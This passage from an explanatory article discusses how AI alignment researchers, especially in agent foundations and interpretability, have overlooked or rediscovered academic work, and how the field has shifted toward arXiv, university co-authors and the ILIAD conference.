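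Merton also saw some benefit in duplication, because a discovery that several people make is more likely to become widely known. Defenders of reframing could cite this argument, which applies best when a rediscovery reaches people who would not have read the original, as Tai's did.

### Changes since 2023

Formal publication now separates alignment researchers from academics less than it once did. According to Transformer, machine learning researchers of all kinds rely on the preprint server arXiv to share work before peer review, and many have read the important papers before they are presented at a conference. Safety research has also become a popular subject in computer science departments.

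Several recent agent foundations papers have authors at universities or large companies. The 2024 paper on factored sets, which Garrabrant wrote with academic co-authors, cites related research better than earlier work on the topic did. But the format of an academic paper does not alone ensure a literature search, and Wentworth and Lorell still missed the work on common information in their 2025 paper.

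The field has also gained a conference, ILIAD, for mathematical work on alignment. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) dismissed most alignment research but praised ILIAD as one of the few places where research was heading in the right direction. One of the conference's organizers was flattered but uneasy. The organizer thought that contempt for mainstream research was hardening in parts of the LessWrong community, and that an attitude of isolation and superiority had long existed around MIRI. Adam Shai, another researcher, included himself among those who reject the mainstream approach and said they have to demonstrate something better or risk becoming outsiders who discuss interesting ideas but make no progress.

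Others replied that the mainstream approach prevails by default, so people who think it will fail have to argue against it. They may be right about alignment strategy, but most of the precedents for agent foundations come from other subjects, such as information theory and the philosophy of planning. A low opinion of current AI safety research is no reason to avoid those subjects.

Interpretability researchers still faced Casper's complaint in 2025. Transformer reported that academics who study language processing were frustrated with newcomers who ignored the main academic venues and tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. But some of these academics had moved into the newcomers' field, attracted by students who needed advisers and funders who needed people to support. Agent foundations is much smaller and has less money and fewer students to attract specialists from outside.
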